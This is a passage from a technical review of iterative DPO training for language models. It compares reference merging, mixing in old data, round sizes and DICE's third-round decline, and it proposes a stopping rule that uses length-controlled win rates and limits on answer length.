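| Equal average of earlier models | 62.4 | 63.7 | 31.6 |
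| Learned average | 62.9 | 68.4 | 38.8 |

Merging prevented the drop in round 3. With no reversed labels, ordinary iterative DPO's win rate kept rising, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%, but merging still did better, at 70.8%. With half or more of the labels reversed, win rates stayed near or below 50% under both methods.

Fu and Xue identify length bias as a problem of iterative DPO but report no answer lengths, so it is unknown whether merging keeps answers shorter. Reversed labels are also a poor substitute for length bias, because they are random errors and length bias is consistent.

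The simplified model of repeated rounds gives a rough idea of what merging could do. Suppose that each round adds one unit of push toward length, measured from the reference, and that merging models averages their log-probabilities. The total push is then:

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Equal average of earlier models | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
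| Original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Merging the models with equal weights slows the growth in length but doesn't stop it, and it slows improvement in quality in the same way. Learned weights might restrain length less, because they could shift toward the later, wordier models if the chosen answers tend to be longer.

The evidence does not always favor a steadier reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports a comparison from work on M-DPO in which an updated reference gave better results than a fixed one.

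*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when both the answers and the reference come from the latest policy. It proves that large updates combined with mostly self-generated answers can cause two kinds of failure. If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can swing back and forth indefinitely. If the answers have a consistent order, the policy can collapse onto a few of them. A judge that simply prefers longer answers ranks them consistently, so the collapse would be toward the longest ones. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee stability.

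#### Mixing in old data

Developers can also anchor the policy through the training data. In DICE, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the self-generated pairs with pairs from the original preference dataset. Replacing half of them worked best for Zephyr-7B, and replacing a tenth worked best for Llama-3-8B.

Mixing in old data didn't control length by itself. Without a length penalty, Zephyr's answers were about as long with half old data as with none. With the penalty, the old data made them 12% shorter.

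Training on only old data was worse. A second pass over the same preference pairs lowered Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 13.4% to about 5%, whether or not the team updated the reference model.

### Many small rounds or a few large ones

The number of rounds matters less if each round is short. Shen and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B by dividing a fixed number of training pairs into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave higher peak scores and more stable training. Shrinking the rounds further brought only marginal gains, so they settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

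They suggest that small rounds help because the answers and the reference model stay closer to the current policy. They link the extra length in iterative training to its larger number of steps, so their results don't show that splitting a fixed amount of training into more rounds lengthens answers. Developers comparing runs should count total pairs as well as rounds.

### The drop in DICE's third round

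DICE improved both of its base models for two rounds, but a third round erased most of the gain. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results:

| Base model and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, length-controlled win rate (%) | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, raw win rate (%) | 10.7 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate (%) | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
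| Llama-3-8B, raw win rate (%) | 15.5 | 25.8 | 31.0 | 26.2 |

The length-controlled win rates fell by almost 7 points, too much to be chance. Chen and colleagues don't report lengths for each round, but answers probably kept getting longer despite DICE's length penalty, because Llama's raw win rate was 3.4 points above its length-controlled rate after round 2 and 5.6 points above it after round 3.

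Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suggest, but did not test, that new prompts might reduce the drop. When they replaced DICE's reward with an LLM judge and again reused prompts, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in round 3, while Zephyr's hardly changed. DICE's own reward is therefore not the only possible cause. New prompts may not be enough, since Wu and colleagues used different prompts in each round and their DPO run still declined slightly in round 3.

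These models had also been trained with DPO before DICE began, so DICE's third round was their fourth stage of preference training. A developer who starts from a released chat model should also count the preference training that model has already had.

### A rule for when to stop

A stopping rule should use measurements that the training judge doesn't control. After each round, developers could keep the new model only if it meets three conditions:

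1. Its length-controlled win rate is at least 2 points higher than that of the last model they kept. This is about one standard error for the difference between two rates measured on 805 prompts.
2. Its answers are at most 25% longer than the original model's, unless independent readers find the extra text useful.
3. Its accuracy on tasks with checkable answers has not clearly fallen.

If the new model fails, developers go back to the last model they kept. They can then stop, or change something, such as the prompts or the length control, and try another round.

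The length limit applies to total growth since the original model because small increases compound. A limit of 15% per round would allow 52% growth over three rounds. The 25% limit is a judgment about how much growth users will accept. Developers could set similar limits for bold text, lists and emoji.

The IPO run of Wu and colleagues on Mistral-7B shows how the first two conditions work:

| Round | Length (characters) | Growth since start | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Decision |
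|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,676 | – | 14.7 | 17.1 | – |
| 1 | 1,693 | 1% | 20.8 | 23.8 | Keep and continue |
| 2 | 2,660 | 59% | 23.4 | 21.1 | Return to round 1 and stop |
| 3 | 2,760 | 65% | 22.5 | 20.1 | Not needed |

Under the rule, a developer would keep the model from round 1. Its answers are 39% shorter than those from round 3, and its length-controlled win rate is 3.7 points higher. Based on raw win rate alone, the developer would have kept the model from round 2.

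Shen and colleagues chose their final models by the highest Arena-Hard win rate, which does not adjust for length. Whatever measure developers use to choose a round, they should report the final result on prompts that were not used to make the choice, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

The rule can also stop a useful run too early. Applied to SPPO on the same base model, it would keep round 2 and reject round 3, whose length-controlled win rate was 1.6 points higher and whose answers were 144 characters longer. Using four times as many test prompts would halve the noise and allow a threshold of 1 point, which round 3 would pass. But round 3's answers were 29% longer than the original model's, so readers would still have to decide whether the extra text was worthwhile.
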